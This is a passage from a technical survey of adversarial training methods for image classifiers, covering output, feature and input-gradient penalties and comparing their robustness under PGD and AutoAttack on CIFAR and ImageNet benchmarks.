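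A follow-up method, NuAT, penalises the output differences for a whole batch together. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training* (2021), Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues arrange these differences in a matrix with one row per image and penalise its *nuclear norm*, the sum of its singular values. This norm is never smaller than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a small nuclear norm guarantees that the squared distances are small too.

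Neither penalty reliably prevents catastrophic overfitting. In *Make Some Noise*, de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) found that both methods suffer from it at larger budgets with their default settings. Their remedy adds random noise of up to twice the budget before the gradient step and does not clip the result back to the budget. With this noise, neither GAT nor NuAT overfitted catastrophically, and both penalties usually still helped. At a budget of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, noise alone gave 41.56% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts, GAT alone gave 43.34%, and the two together gave 44.97%.

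For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods with one architecture per dataset and the same training schedule, including label smoothing and weight averaging. The table compares GAT and NuAT with multi-step adversarial training under the same conditions, with results averaged over three runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10, PGD-50 (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, PGD-50 (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) | Tiny ImageNet, AutoAttack (%) |
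|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 53.81 | 49.15 | 26.67 | 22.06 | 11.33 |
| NuAT | 54.63 | 50.10 | 21.63 | 14.41 | 10.20 |
| Multi-step training | 54.17 | 50.49 | 31.90 | 26.90 | 19.77 |

On CIFAR-10, GAT and NuAT both come close to multi-step training in well under half the training time. On the datasets with more classes, both fall far behind, though for different reasons. GAT's gap between PGD and AutoAttack on CIFAR-100 is no larger than that of multi-step training, so its lower robustness is already visible under PGD. Its clean accuracy there is also eight points higher, which suggests that its penalty is too weak. NuAT's results on CIFAR-100 look more like gradient masking. Its accuracy is 25.37% under PGD-10, 21.63% under PGD-50 and 14.41% under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 14 points across the three runs.

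### Tests that expose false robustness

Square Attack exposed the unstable TRADES runs by lowering accuracy more than PGD did, one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. But a gradient-free attack can also get stuck. On MNIST, SPSA with a single start reduced the accuracy of Mosbach and colleagues' logit squeezing network to 54.1%. This was lower than the 70.6% under default PGD but far above the 5.0% under their strongest PGD attack.

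That PGD attack used larger steps, more of them and many restarts. The effect of each setting varies between networks. On MNIST, 200 larger steps lowered the squeezing network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and 10,000 restarts caused the rest of the drop. More steps did not lower the accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's paired network, for which SPSA was the more informative test. Accuracy that stays flat as steps increase is therefore reassuring only if the network also withstands restarts and a different kind of attack.

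Changing an attack's loss can lower a model's accuracy more than adding steps. Sriramanan and colleagues designed an attack that increases the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class beats the correct one. Early on, it also increases the squared distance from the clean output, which smooths the loss surface while the attack's direction is being set. The weight on this second term falls to zero as the attack proceeds. A single 100-step run lowered the accuracy of the GAT-trained ResNet-18 to 47.76%, compared with 53.08% after 500 steps of ordinary PGD. AutoAttack's result was only half a point lower.

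Another sign on that list, a larger budget that doesn't raise the attacker's success, can reveal one-step failures. *SORA* describes a network that had overfitted to FGSM at 8/255. FGSM at 2/255 sharply lowered its accuracy, but accuracy remained high at 6/255.

Convergence measures examine the attack directly. For an attack that has reached $x^k$ from the clean image $x$, with $g$ the input gradient at $x^k$, FOSC is

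$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \epsilon\|g\|_1 - (x^k - x)\cdot g$$

This is a linear estimate of how much further the attack could raise the loss within the budget. Suppose an image has two pixels, the budget is 8 levels and the gradient is (0.02, −0.01). A perturbation of (8, −8) gives $0.24 - 0.24 = 0$, so by this estimate the attack cannot raise the loss further. A perturbation of (8, 8) gives $0.24 - 0.08 = 0.16$, because the second pixel has moved the wrong way. A related measure averages the cosine similarity between the gradient signs at different steps of the attack, and low values mean the attack keeps changing direction. In the unstable TRADES run that Li and colleagues tracked, both measures changed sharply in the same epoch, while accuracy under PGD-10 barely moved.

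However, FOSC is also zero when the gradient is zero, so a network with a saturated softmax can pass this test even though PGD makes no progress.

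## Regularising features

A penalty on logits or probabilities compares only the network's outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. Feature losses compare the activations of an earlier layer, usually the features $h(x)$ that the final layer turns into logits. Several early designs appeared much more robust under PGD than under AutoAttack. More recent ones remain robust under AutoAttack but mostly improve clean accuracy.

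### Why constrain an internal layer

On CIFAR-10, the final layer of a ResNet-18 maps the 512 features of the last hidden layer to ten logits. The features can therefore change along at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. Unlike an output penalty, a feature penalty discourages these changes, even though they cannot affect the prediction. The practical argument for a feature penalty is that features hold more information about an image than ten logits do, so matching them gives the network more to learn from.

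Keeping the features close also keeps the outputs close. If $w_k$ is the final layer's weight vector for class $k$, then

$$\big|(z_y - z_k) - (z'_y - z'_k)\big| \le \|w_y - w_k\|\;\|h(x) - h(x')\|$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the clean and adversarial logits. An attack must move the features by at least the clean logit gap divided by $\|w_y - w_k\|$ before class $k$ can overtake the correct class.

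The basic loss is cross-entropy on the adversarial image plus the feature distance:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x',y) + \beta\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2$$

Liu and JaJa (2018), in *Feature Prioritization and Regularization Improve Standard Accuracy and Adversarial Robustness*, argued that adversarial training only requires a clean image and its adversarial version to be on the same side of the decision boundary, whereas this loss also requires their features to be close. On CIFAR-10 with a small residual network, the loss raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 38.64% to 43.70% and lowered clean accuracy from 80.79% to 79.52%. The gain was only 2.9 points under a 100-step Carlini–Wagner attack, and there was no gain against examples transferred from another network that were made with 20 or more PGD steps. These tests predate AutoAttack.

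The Euclidean distance has a loophole. If a network halves all its features and doubles the final layer's weights, its logits stay the same but the distance halves. Shrinking the logits at least raises the cross-entropy slightly, but here the only deterrent is weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. Most later methods therefore use the cosine distance, which ignores length:

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

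The feature vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a Euclidean distance of 2.83 and a cosine distance of 0.4. Halving both vectors reduces the Euclidean distance to 1.41 but leaves the cosine distance unchanged.

### Triplet losses

Minimising either distance pulls an attacked image towards its original, regardless of which other images are nearby. In *Metric Learning for Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2019) plotted the features of attacked images and found that attacks move them towards the class the network wrongly predicts. In an undefended network, the features end up in the middle of that class. Plain adversarial training and logit pairing reduced this shift but did not eliminate it.

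Their remedy comes from metric learning, which trains a network so that distances between features reflect similarity. A *triplet loss* compares an anchor with a positive example from the same class and a negative example from another class. In their version the anchor is the adversarial image $x'$, and the other two are clean images, $x_p$ and $x_n$:

$$\max\big(0,\; d(h(x'),h(x_p)) - d(h(x'),h(x_n)) + m\big)$$

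The loss is zero when the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin $m$. The full objective is the sum of this loss, the adversarial cross-entropy and a small penalty on the length of the features. The training attack uses cross-entropy alone.

The loss depends heavily on the choice of negative. Suppose the positive is at a distance of 0.30 and the margin is 0.10. A random image from another class might be at 0.80, which gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from it. An image at 0.25 gives a loss of 0.15. Mao and colleagues therefore use the nearest wrong-class image, and they search only within the batch because searching the whole training set would take too long.

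On CIFAR-10, training with random negatives gave 49.94% accuracy under PGD-20 but 45.55% when the attack restarted 20 times, about the same as plain adversarial training (45.21%). Training with the nearest negatives gave 50.03% after 20 restarts. Croce and Hein later tested this model under AutoAttack and measured 47.41%, against 44.04% for plain adversarial training. Its lead therefore shrank from 4.8 points to about 3.4, and its clean accuracy was about one point lower than that of the plain model.

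*Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019) proposed adding a similar loss to existing defences, using the $\ell_\infty$ distance on the output of the last fully connected layer. In *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) also point to two practical drawbacks of triplet methods, the computation they need and the bias that sampling can introduce when classes differ in size.

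Pushing classes apart may also discard useful information. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. They multiplied each feature by its weight in the final layer to find how much it contributed to a class's logit, then compared these contributions between classes. In plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the overlap in contributions between classes grew until epoch 108, when test robustness peaked, and shrank as the network overfitted.

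Wei and colleagues argue that the training loss penalises a wheel feature for raising the logit for "truck" on a picture of a car, even though the feature helps to rule out the eight animal and vehicle classes without wheels of that kind. A triplet loss that separates cars from trucks would add to the pressure against using this feature. However, Wei and colleagues did not test a triplet loss, and Mao and colleagues' model did gain robustness.

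### Feature scattering

*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) uses feature distance to choose the perturbation. Its attack perturbs a whole batch together and does not use labels. This is meant to avoid *label leaking*, in which the perturbation depends so closely on the label that the network can predict the label from the perturbation and ignore the image.

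For clean images $x_i$ and perturbed images $x'_j$, the attack maximises the *optimal transport distance*, the lowest total cost of matching one set of features to the other:

$$D = \min_{T}\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\; d\big(f(x_i), f(x'_j)\big)$$

The matrix $T$ specifies how much of each clean image to match with each perturbed one. If the images in a batch of $n$ are weighted equally, each row and column of $T$ sums to $1/n$. The function $f$ is the network up to the softmax, so the "features" are in effect the logits. The network then trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the perturbed images and their labels, with no added term in the loss.

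Because of the matching, an attack can move every image's features without increasing the transport distance. Suppose two images have features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a perturbation exchanges them. Each image's features have moved by a cosine distance of 1, but the transport distance is zero because $T$ can match each clean image with the other perturbed one. To increase the transport distance, the attack has to change the distribution of features across the batch. Zhang and Wang saw this as an advantage over attacks that only push images towards the nearest decision boundary.

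Croce and Hein report results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last model in their results, by Aamir Mustafa and colleagues, forces the features of each class into a separate region.

| Model | Clean (%) | Robust accuracy originally reported (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.04 |
| Triplet loss | 86.21 | 50.03 | 47.41 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98 | 60.6 | 36.64 |
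| Class separation (Mustafa) | 89.16 | 32.32 | 0.28 |

Feature scattering went from 13.6 points above plain adversarial training to 7.4 below it. The model kept 64.42% accuracy against AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD but only 37.29% against its version with targeted logit ratios, so it had become resistant mainly to attacks on cross-entropy. One plausible cause is that the training perturbations rarely take the shortest route to a particular wrong class, which is the route a targeted attack tries to find. Leaving out the label is probably not the cause, since the attack in TRADES does not use it either.

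### Hypersphere embedding

Pang and colleagues build the constraint into the final layer. *Hypersphere embedding* rescales the feature vector and each class's weight vector to length 1 and removes the bias, so each logit is the cosine of an angle:

$$z_k = \cos\theta_k = \frac{w_k\cdot h(x)}{\|w_k\|\,\|h(x)\|}$$

During training, the cross-entropy uses the logit $s(\cos\theta_k - m)$ for the correct class and $s\cos\theta_k$ for the others, with scale $s = 15$ and margin $m = 0.2$. The correct class therefore has the largest logit only if its cosine exceeds every other class's by more than 0.2.

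The main argument for normalising features is that it strengthens the attack. Without a bias term, changing the length of the feature vector never changes the predicted class, so any part of a perturbation that does this is wasted. When Pang and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained network with two PGD steps, its accuracy was 50.37% under the usual attack and 33.75% when the attack normalised the features. Stronger perturbations per step should make adversarial training more efficient. Normalisation also keeps easy images from dominating the weight updates through ever longer feature vectors.

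They added this change to plain adversarial training and to TRADES, and tested both with a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The feature attack in the table works directly on the features, and FAB is one of AutoAttack's four components.

| Attack | Plain (%) | Plain, with embedding (%) | TRADES (%) | TRADES, with embedding (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.97 | 59.36 | 56.48 | 62.02 |
| PGD-500 | 51.63 | 57.59 | 54.84 | 60.75 |
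| Feature attack | 52.38 | 52.88 | 55.09 | 58.13 |
| FAB | 51.23 | 54.45 | 53.58 | 53.50 |

The last two rows show little of the five- to six-point gain seen under PGD. Pang and colleagues also ran an adaptive PGD attack that included the training scale and margin. With 500 steps, it lowered the accuracy of the plain version with embedding from 57.59% to 52.54%, leaving a lead of 0.9 points.

The missing scale probably explains the difference. In the ordinary attack the logits lie between −1 and 1, so the softmax is nearly flat. Suppose the correct class has a cosine of 0.6, its closest rival 0.5 and the other eight classes 0. The rival then has only 17% of the probability that goes to wrong classes, so most of the gradient's weight falls on classes the attack is unlikely to reach. Multiplying the logits by 15 raises the rival's share above 99%. The ablation results are consistent with this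 explanation. Normalising only the features gave 54.46% under PGD-20 and normalising only the weights gave 53.93%, but normalising both, which is needed to confine the logits, gave 58.95%.

Under AutoAttack, a WRN-34-10 with hypersphere embedding reached 53.16%, and a wider WRN-34-20 reached 53.74%. *D2R* reports 51.69% for a WRN-34-10 with plain adversarial training, so the real gain may be about 1.5 points, although the training set-ups differed. On ImageNet, a gain of 8.5 points for a ResNet-50 was measured with ordinary 50-step PGD and could also shrink under AutoAttack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) keeps the normalised final layer and adds penalties on the angles.

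### Copying a normally trained network

All of these methods compare features or logits from a single network, which is still being trained to resist attacks. Another option is to take the target from a separate network trained only on clean images, which makes it more accurate on them. This is a form of knowledge distillation.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, applied this to logits. Their method, LBGAT, trains a clean network $T$ alongside the robust one and minimises

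$$\|z(x') - z_T(x)\|_2^2 + \mathrm{CE}_T(x,y)$$

The robust network has no cross-entropy term of its own and learns the labels only through $T$. When Cui and colleagues added one, accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.55% to 55.50%. They think the clean network's logits carry useful information about which classes resemble each other. For instance, mistaking a dog for a cat is understandable, but an attack can make an adversarially trained network mistake a dog for a truck.

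The first experiment used a fixed clean network and reached 67.72% clean accuracy and 30.20% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-100. Training the clean network alongside the robust one raised accuracy under PGD-20 to 34.30%, even though this clean network was smaller, while clean accuracy fell to 66.29%. When the two train together, the clean network can adjust its logits to ones the robust network can reproduce under attack.

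Evaluation with AutoAttack confirms the clean accuracy, but little of the robustness gain remains. The following results are for a WRN-34-10. The LBGAT versions build on TRADES, with or without its KL term.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 52.64 | 56.50 | 26.87 |
| LBGAT, no KL term | 88.22 | 52.86 | 70.03 | 27.05 |
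| LBGAT, KL term with β = 6 | 81.98 | 53.14 | 60.43 | 29.34 |

Without the KL term, LBGAT raises clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 13.5 points at the same robustness. Restoring the term raises robust accuracy by 2.3 points but lowers clean accuracy by 9.6 points.

ARREST, which Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, moves the target from logits to features. It first trains a network normally and keeps a frozen copy $T$. The original then continues training on adversarial images for 20 epochs with the loss

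$$\mathrm{CE}(x',y) + \beta\, d\big(h(x'), h_T(x)\big)$$

with $\beta = 50$ and the cosine distance. A further rule, *noisy replay*, applies in the first ten epochs. If the clean features have turned more than a set angle away from the frozen network's, such as 30 degrees, the method replaces the adversarial perturbation with random noise for that image. Using the unperturbed image instead failed completely, as robustness did not improve at all.

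Suzuki and colleagues compared several targets under the same fine-tuning procedure, using a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10. This makes their study one of the cleaner comparisons of features with logits.

| Fine-tuning with | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added term | 87.54 | 48.74 |
| Distance between logits | 87.45 | 49.62 |
| Distance between attention maps | 87.70 | 49.05 |
| Distance between features | 88.52 | 50.20 |
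| Noisy replay only | 88.94 | 48.63 |
| Feature distance and noisy replay (ARREST) | 90.24 | 50.20 |

An attention map here is the sum of the features over channels, so it records only where in the image they are active. Penalising features instead of logits gave 1.1 points higher clean accuracy and 0.6 points higher robust accuracy. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that a penalty on logits or attention maps constrains the underlying features only weakly. They also measured the cosine similarity between each network's features on clean images and those of the normally trained network. It was 0.255 for plain adversarial training from scratch, 0.753 after fine-tuning alone and 0.901 for ARREST.

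Staying so close to a normally trained network reduces robustness. On CIFAR-100, ARREST reached 73.05% clean accuracy but only 24.32% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.25% and 26.73% for LBGAT.

### Two directions of pull

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, tried to get the benefit of a clean target without a second network. They call their method *asymmetric representation-regularised adversarial training* (AR-AT). It starts from a simple feature loss with weights $a$, $b$ and $\beta$:

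$$a\,\mathrm{CE}(x',y) + b\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \beta\, d(h',h)$$

where $h$ and $h'$ are the clean and adversarial features. The distance moves both of them, much as the KL term of TRADES moves both predictions. The stop-gradient $\mathrm{sg}$ separates the two movements, because $d(h',h)$ has the same gradient as

$$d\big(h',\mathrm{sg}(h)\big) + d\big(\mathrm{sg}(h'),h\big)$$

The part of the loss that holds the clean features constant moves the adversarial features towards them, which Waseda and colleagues call purification. The part that holds the adversarial features constant moves the clean features towards the adversarial ones, which they call corruption.

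For example, with a single linear layer $V$, the clean features are $Vx$ and the adversarial features are $Vx + V\delta$. Purification reduces $V\delta$, the effect of the attack. Corruption moves $Vx$ towards $Vx + V\delta$, even though $\delta$ depends on the current weights and the attack's random start and so carries no lasting information about the image.

Waseda and colleagues then looked for *gradient conflict*, where lowering one loss raises another because their gradients point in opposing directions. With the simple loss, the gradients of the classification and distance terms conflicted for over 40% of the network's parameters, and their cosine similarity stayed near zero. This alone is weak evidence, since two unrelated gradients would conflict for about half the parameters. They got more informative results by training with each part of the distance separately, which produced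 strong conflict with corruption alone but little with purification alone.

The obvious remedy is to apply a stop-gradient to the clean features, which keeps only purification. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised the average gradient similarity from 0.06 to 0.68 but lowered both clean and robust accuracy. Waseda and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to *batch normalisation*. During training, a batch normalisation layer subtracts the batch's mean from each activation, divides by the batch's standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time it uses running averages from training instead. If an activation averages 0 on clean images and 2 on adversarial ones, a shared layer uses a mean near 1, which is wrong for both. Without the corruption part, the clean and adversarial features move further apart, so the shared statistics fit both less well.

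*Split batch normalisation* gives clean images their own normalisation layers during training and shares all other weights. At test time, every image passes through the normalisation layers for adversarial images. Earlier work also used separate layers, but getting the best results required knowing which inputs were adversarial.

| ResNet-18, feature distance with | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | Gradient similarity, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
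|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 82.93 | 46.50 | 0.06 | 60.23 | 19.66 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 | 45.21 | 0.68 | 61.55 | 20.15 |
| Split normalisation | 84.35 | 47.96 | 0.14 | 62.41 | 22.45 |
| Both | 85.51 | 49.30 | 0.59 | 67.04 | 22.25 |

Split normalisation helps in every case. With a WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, it accounts for most of the robustness gain, raising AutoAttack accuracy from 41.17% to 47.31%, and adding the stop-gradient raises it further to 47.98%. On CIFAR-100, adding the stop-gradient to the ResNet-18 with split layers raises clean accuracy by 4.6 points but does not improve robustness. Gradient similarity poorly predicts clean accuracy and robustness. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest similarity has the lowest accuracy, both clean and under attack.

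AR-AT has three further parts. The first is a *predictor*, a small two-layer network trained to reproduce the clean features from the adversarial ones. The distance applies to its output instead of to $h'$ directly. The predictor is meant to absorb some of the variation in the attacks so that the classifier's weights change less abruptly. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy but left AutoAttack accuracy at 49.30%. The second part applies the distance at several layers. The third sets $a$ to the previous epoch's clean training accuracy and $b$ to $1-a$, so an accuracy of 80% gives weights of 0.8 on the adversarial images and 0.2 on the clean ones.

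### How much AR-AT gains

Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent. Waseda and colleagues took the ARREST figures from the ARREST paper and ran the other methods themselves. The last version also uses stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over part of training.

| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
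|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 83.77 / 42.42 | 55.82 / 19.50 | 86.06 / 46.26 | 59.83 / 23.94 |
| TRADES | 81.25 / 48.54 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 57.61 / 26.88 |
| MART | 82.15 / 47.83 | 54.54 / 26.04 | 86.10 / 49.11 | 57.75 / 24.89 |
| LBGAT | 85.00 / 48.85 | 65.87 / 23.19 | 88.19 / 52.56 | 68.17 / 26.92 |
| ARREST | 86.63 / 46.14 | – | 90.24 / 50.20 | 73.05 / 24.32 |
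| AR-AT | 87.82 / 49.02 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 72.51 / 24.18 |
| AR-AT with weight averaging | 86.44 / 50.28 | 67.17 / 24.36 | 90.06 / 54.03 | 72.37 / 27.31 |

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AR-AT has 6.6 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and half a point more robust accuracy. The robust gain is about one standard deviation over AR-AT's five runs. With a WRN-34-10, AR-AT is less robust than TRADES by 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. Adding weight averaging to AR-AT reverses this, but the TRADES runs did not use it. MART, which weights its KL term towards misclassified images, has the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, MART is also slightly more robust than AR-AT (59.89% against 59.28%), but AR-AT has 4.6 points more clean accuracy.

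AR-AT's clean accuracy is still useful, because lowering $\beta$ in TRADES would not give the same combination of clean and robust accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' sweep, a ResNet-18 at $\beta = 1$ had 87.01% clean accuracy and 44.68% under PGD-20. AR-AT reaches 87.93% and 52.13% with the same architecture. This gap is much larger than differences in training are likely to explain.

Waseda and colleagues also tested a version of TRADES that keeps the penalty on the outputs but adds a stop-gradient, split normalisation and a cross-entropy term on adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, this version reached 85.62% clean accuracy and 48.58% under AutoAttack. It therefore obtained 4.4 of AR-AT's 6.6 extra points of clean accuracy without a feature loss. The other 2.2 points, and 0.4 points of robust accuracy, came with the move to features and AR-AT's other additions.

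High similarity between clean and adversarial features does not guarantee robustness either. With the simple loss and neither change, the two sets of features had a cosine similarity of 0.9985, the highest of any method Waseda and colleagues measured. LBGAT had the lowest, at 0.9236, but was more robust. A network can make the two sets similar by making all its features less informative.

### Why a separate clean network helps

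Waseda and colleagues think LBGAT and ARREST succeed for the same reasons as AR-AT. With two networks, the adversarial features cannot corrupt the clean ones, and each network has its own batch normalisation. They tested this by training versions in which the clean and adversarial branches shared anywhere from none to all of their layers. The simple feature loss was more robust with separate networks. AR-AT did at least as well when the branches shared layers, so it does not need the second network or its extra memory.

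This account fits ARREST, whose clean network is frozen, better than LBGAT. In LBGAT the squared error also updates the clean network, moving its logits towards the adversarial ones, and Cui and colleagues found that this improved robustness. The difference may be that this update changes a network that nobody uses at test time.

Cui and colleagues had also tried sharing LBGAT's convolution weights between the two networks while keeping their batch normalisation separate. On CIFAR-100, without the KL term, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 27.05% to 24.02% and clean accuracy from 70.03% to 64.89%. The shared version had no stop-gradient, so the corrupting pull acted on the weights that the robust network used. On Waseda and colleagues' account, that should do harm, so these results need not contradict those for AR-AT.

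### Choosing layers and depending on batch normalisation

Unlike output losses, feature losses require choosing which layers to regularise. For AR-AT on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using only the last hidden layer gave 86.28% clean accuracy and 51.78% accuracy under PGD-20. Using every activation in the network's last stage raised these to 87.93% and 52.13%. On a WRN-34-10, adding a layer from an earlier stage to the last hidden layer lowered PGD-20 accuracy from 52.50% to 50.74%. Waseda and colleagues recommend using the last stage but acknowledge that the best choice for new architectures is unclear. The best regularisation weight also differs between networks, at 30 for the ResNet-18 and 100 for the WRN-34-10.

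The dependence on batch normalisation is harder to avoid. When Waseda and colleagues tested their ResNet-18 with the normalisation layers meant for clean images, leaving all other weights unchanged, clean accuracy rose from 87.93% to 92.84% but accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 52.13% to 1.98%. Transformers usually have layer normalisation instead, which computes its statistics separately for each input and so never averages over clean and adversarial images. They may not have the problem that split layers solve, in which case splitting the layers would not help them. Waseda and colleagues leave open whether the split can be adapted to transformers.

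## Penalising the input gradient

Most penalties on outputs and features require an attack on every training batch, but a penalty on the size of the input gradient needs only the clean image. Gradient penalties performed poorly against strong attacks until 2024, when one came within five points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

### From the worst-case loss to a gradient norm

Write $g = \nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y)$ for the input gradient. For a small perturbation $\delta$, a first-order expansion gives

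$$\mathrm{CE}(x+\delta, y) \approx \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + g\cdot\delta$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the FGSM step makes the last term as large as possible, and so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x+\delta, y) \approx \mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

The right side is the clean loss plus a penalty, and training can minimise it without an inner search.

Budgets in other norms lead to other penalties. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that, to first order, an $\ell_p$ attack of size $\epsilon$ raises the loss by $\epsilon\|g\|_q$. Here $\ell_q$ is the *dual* norm of $\ell_p$, meaning that $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The table shows the best attack for a budget of 8 in each norm on a three-pixel image whose loss gradient is (0.03, −0.01, 0.02) per colour level.

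| Norm of the budget | Best perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | (8, −8, 8) | $\ell_1$: 0.060 | 0.48 |
| $\ell_2$ | (6.4, −2.1, 4.3) | $\ell_2$: 0.037 | 0.30 |
| $\ell_1$ | (8, 0, 0) | $\ell_\infty$: 0.030 | 0.24 |

Random noise changes the loss much less than the $\ell_\infty$ attack does. If every pixel moves up or down by 8 levels at random, the change in the loss averages zero and has a typical size of 0.30. The difference between the attack and random noise grows with the number of pixels. With 3,072 gradient entries of equal size, the attack raises the loss by 55 times the typical change from random noise.

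Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also corrected the early argument that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the network. Initial weights are usually smaller for units with more inputs, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows only with the square root of the number of network inputs. They proved this for most common architectures at initialisation. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened under stronger regularisation.

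The same expansion links the penalty to early FGSM training, which averaged the loss on clean and FGSM images. To first order, that average equals $\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\|g\|_1$.

### What the approximation leaves out

The expansion uses only the slope at the clean image. Suppose the loss rises by 0.01 per colour level for the first two levels of a perturbation and by 0.2 per level after that. For a budget of 8 levels, the expansion predicts an increase of 0.08, but the real increase is $2 \times 0.01 + 6 \times 0.2 = 1.22$.

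Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, included this error in a condition for robustness. Let $\ell$ be a loss for which any value below a threshold $\ell_0$ guarantees a correct prediction, and let $\omega(\epsilon)$ be the most by which $\ell$ can exceed its linear estimate within the budget. No perturbation within the budget can then cause an error if

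$$\ell_0 - \ell(x) \;\ge\; \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_q + \omega(\epsilon)$$

A gradient penalty reduces only the first term on the right. Shrinking all of a network's outputs shrinks its gradients, but it also shrinks the gap on the left, so the network is no more robust. Finlay and Oberman could only estimate $\omega(\epsilon)$ by sampling, so the condition gives a heuristic measure of robustness, not a guarantee.

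### Double backpropagation and a shortcut

To lower the penalty, training needs to know how each weight affects the input gradient, which is itself a derivative. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced a method for this in the early 1990s, called *double backpropagation*, to improve accuracy on new data. It has four steps:

1. Run the network forward and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate to the pixels to get $g$, and keep a record of this calculation.
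3. Compute the penalty from $g$ and add it to the loss.
4. Backpropagate the total to the weights, through both the forward pass and the recorded backward pass.

Finlay and Oberman considered this too slow for large networks and replaced the exact derivative with a finite difference. They compute $g$ once, rescale it to a direction $d$ of length 1, and treat $d$ as a constant. Then

$$\|g\|_2^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x + h d) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

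for a small step $h$, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the right side. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, they use the signs of $g$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of pixel values. In effect, this is a tiny FGSM step. With their $h$ of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, each pixel moves by about a twentieth of a colour level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

The shortcut was about 50% faster than double backpropagation on Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks and 10% faster on MNIST. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with four consumer graphics cards took about 33 hours with the penalty and 20 hours without it. Finlay and Oberman add that the finite difference also includes some of the error $\omega(h)$, so minimising it discourages sharp bends in the loss. Because the step is so small, though, this applies only to bends very close to the clean image.

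### Loss gradients and Jacobians

Some methods penalise the *Jacobian* of the outputs, a matrix $J$ with one row per class that contains the derivatives of that class's output with respect to every pixel. If the outputs are logits, the two kinds of penalty are related by

$$g = J^\top (p - y)$$

where $p$ is the predicted distribution and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A loss-gradient penalty therefore constrains one weighted combination of the rows, while a Jacobian penalty constrains them all.

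Because of the factor $p - y$, a network can easily reduce the loss gradient without becoming more robust. Take a linear two-class classifier with score $s = w\cdot x$ and logistic loss. On a positive example, the $\ell_1$ norm of the loss gradient is $(1-\sigma(s))\,\|w\|_1$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. If $s = 1$ and $\|w\|_1 = 2$, the norm is 0.54. Multiplying all the weights by five raises $s$ to 5 and lowers the norm to 0.07, but the decision boundary does not move, so the classifier is as easy to fool as before. A penalty on the $\ell_1$ norm of the score's gradient would instead rise from 2 to 10.

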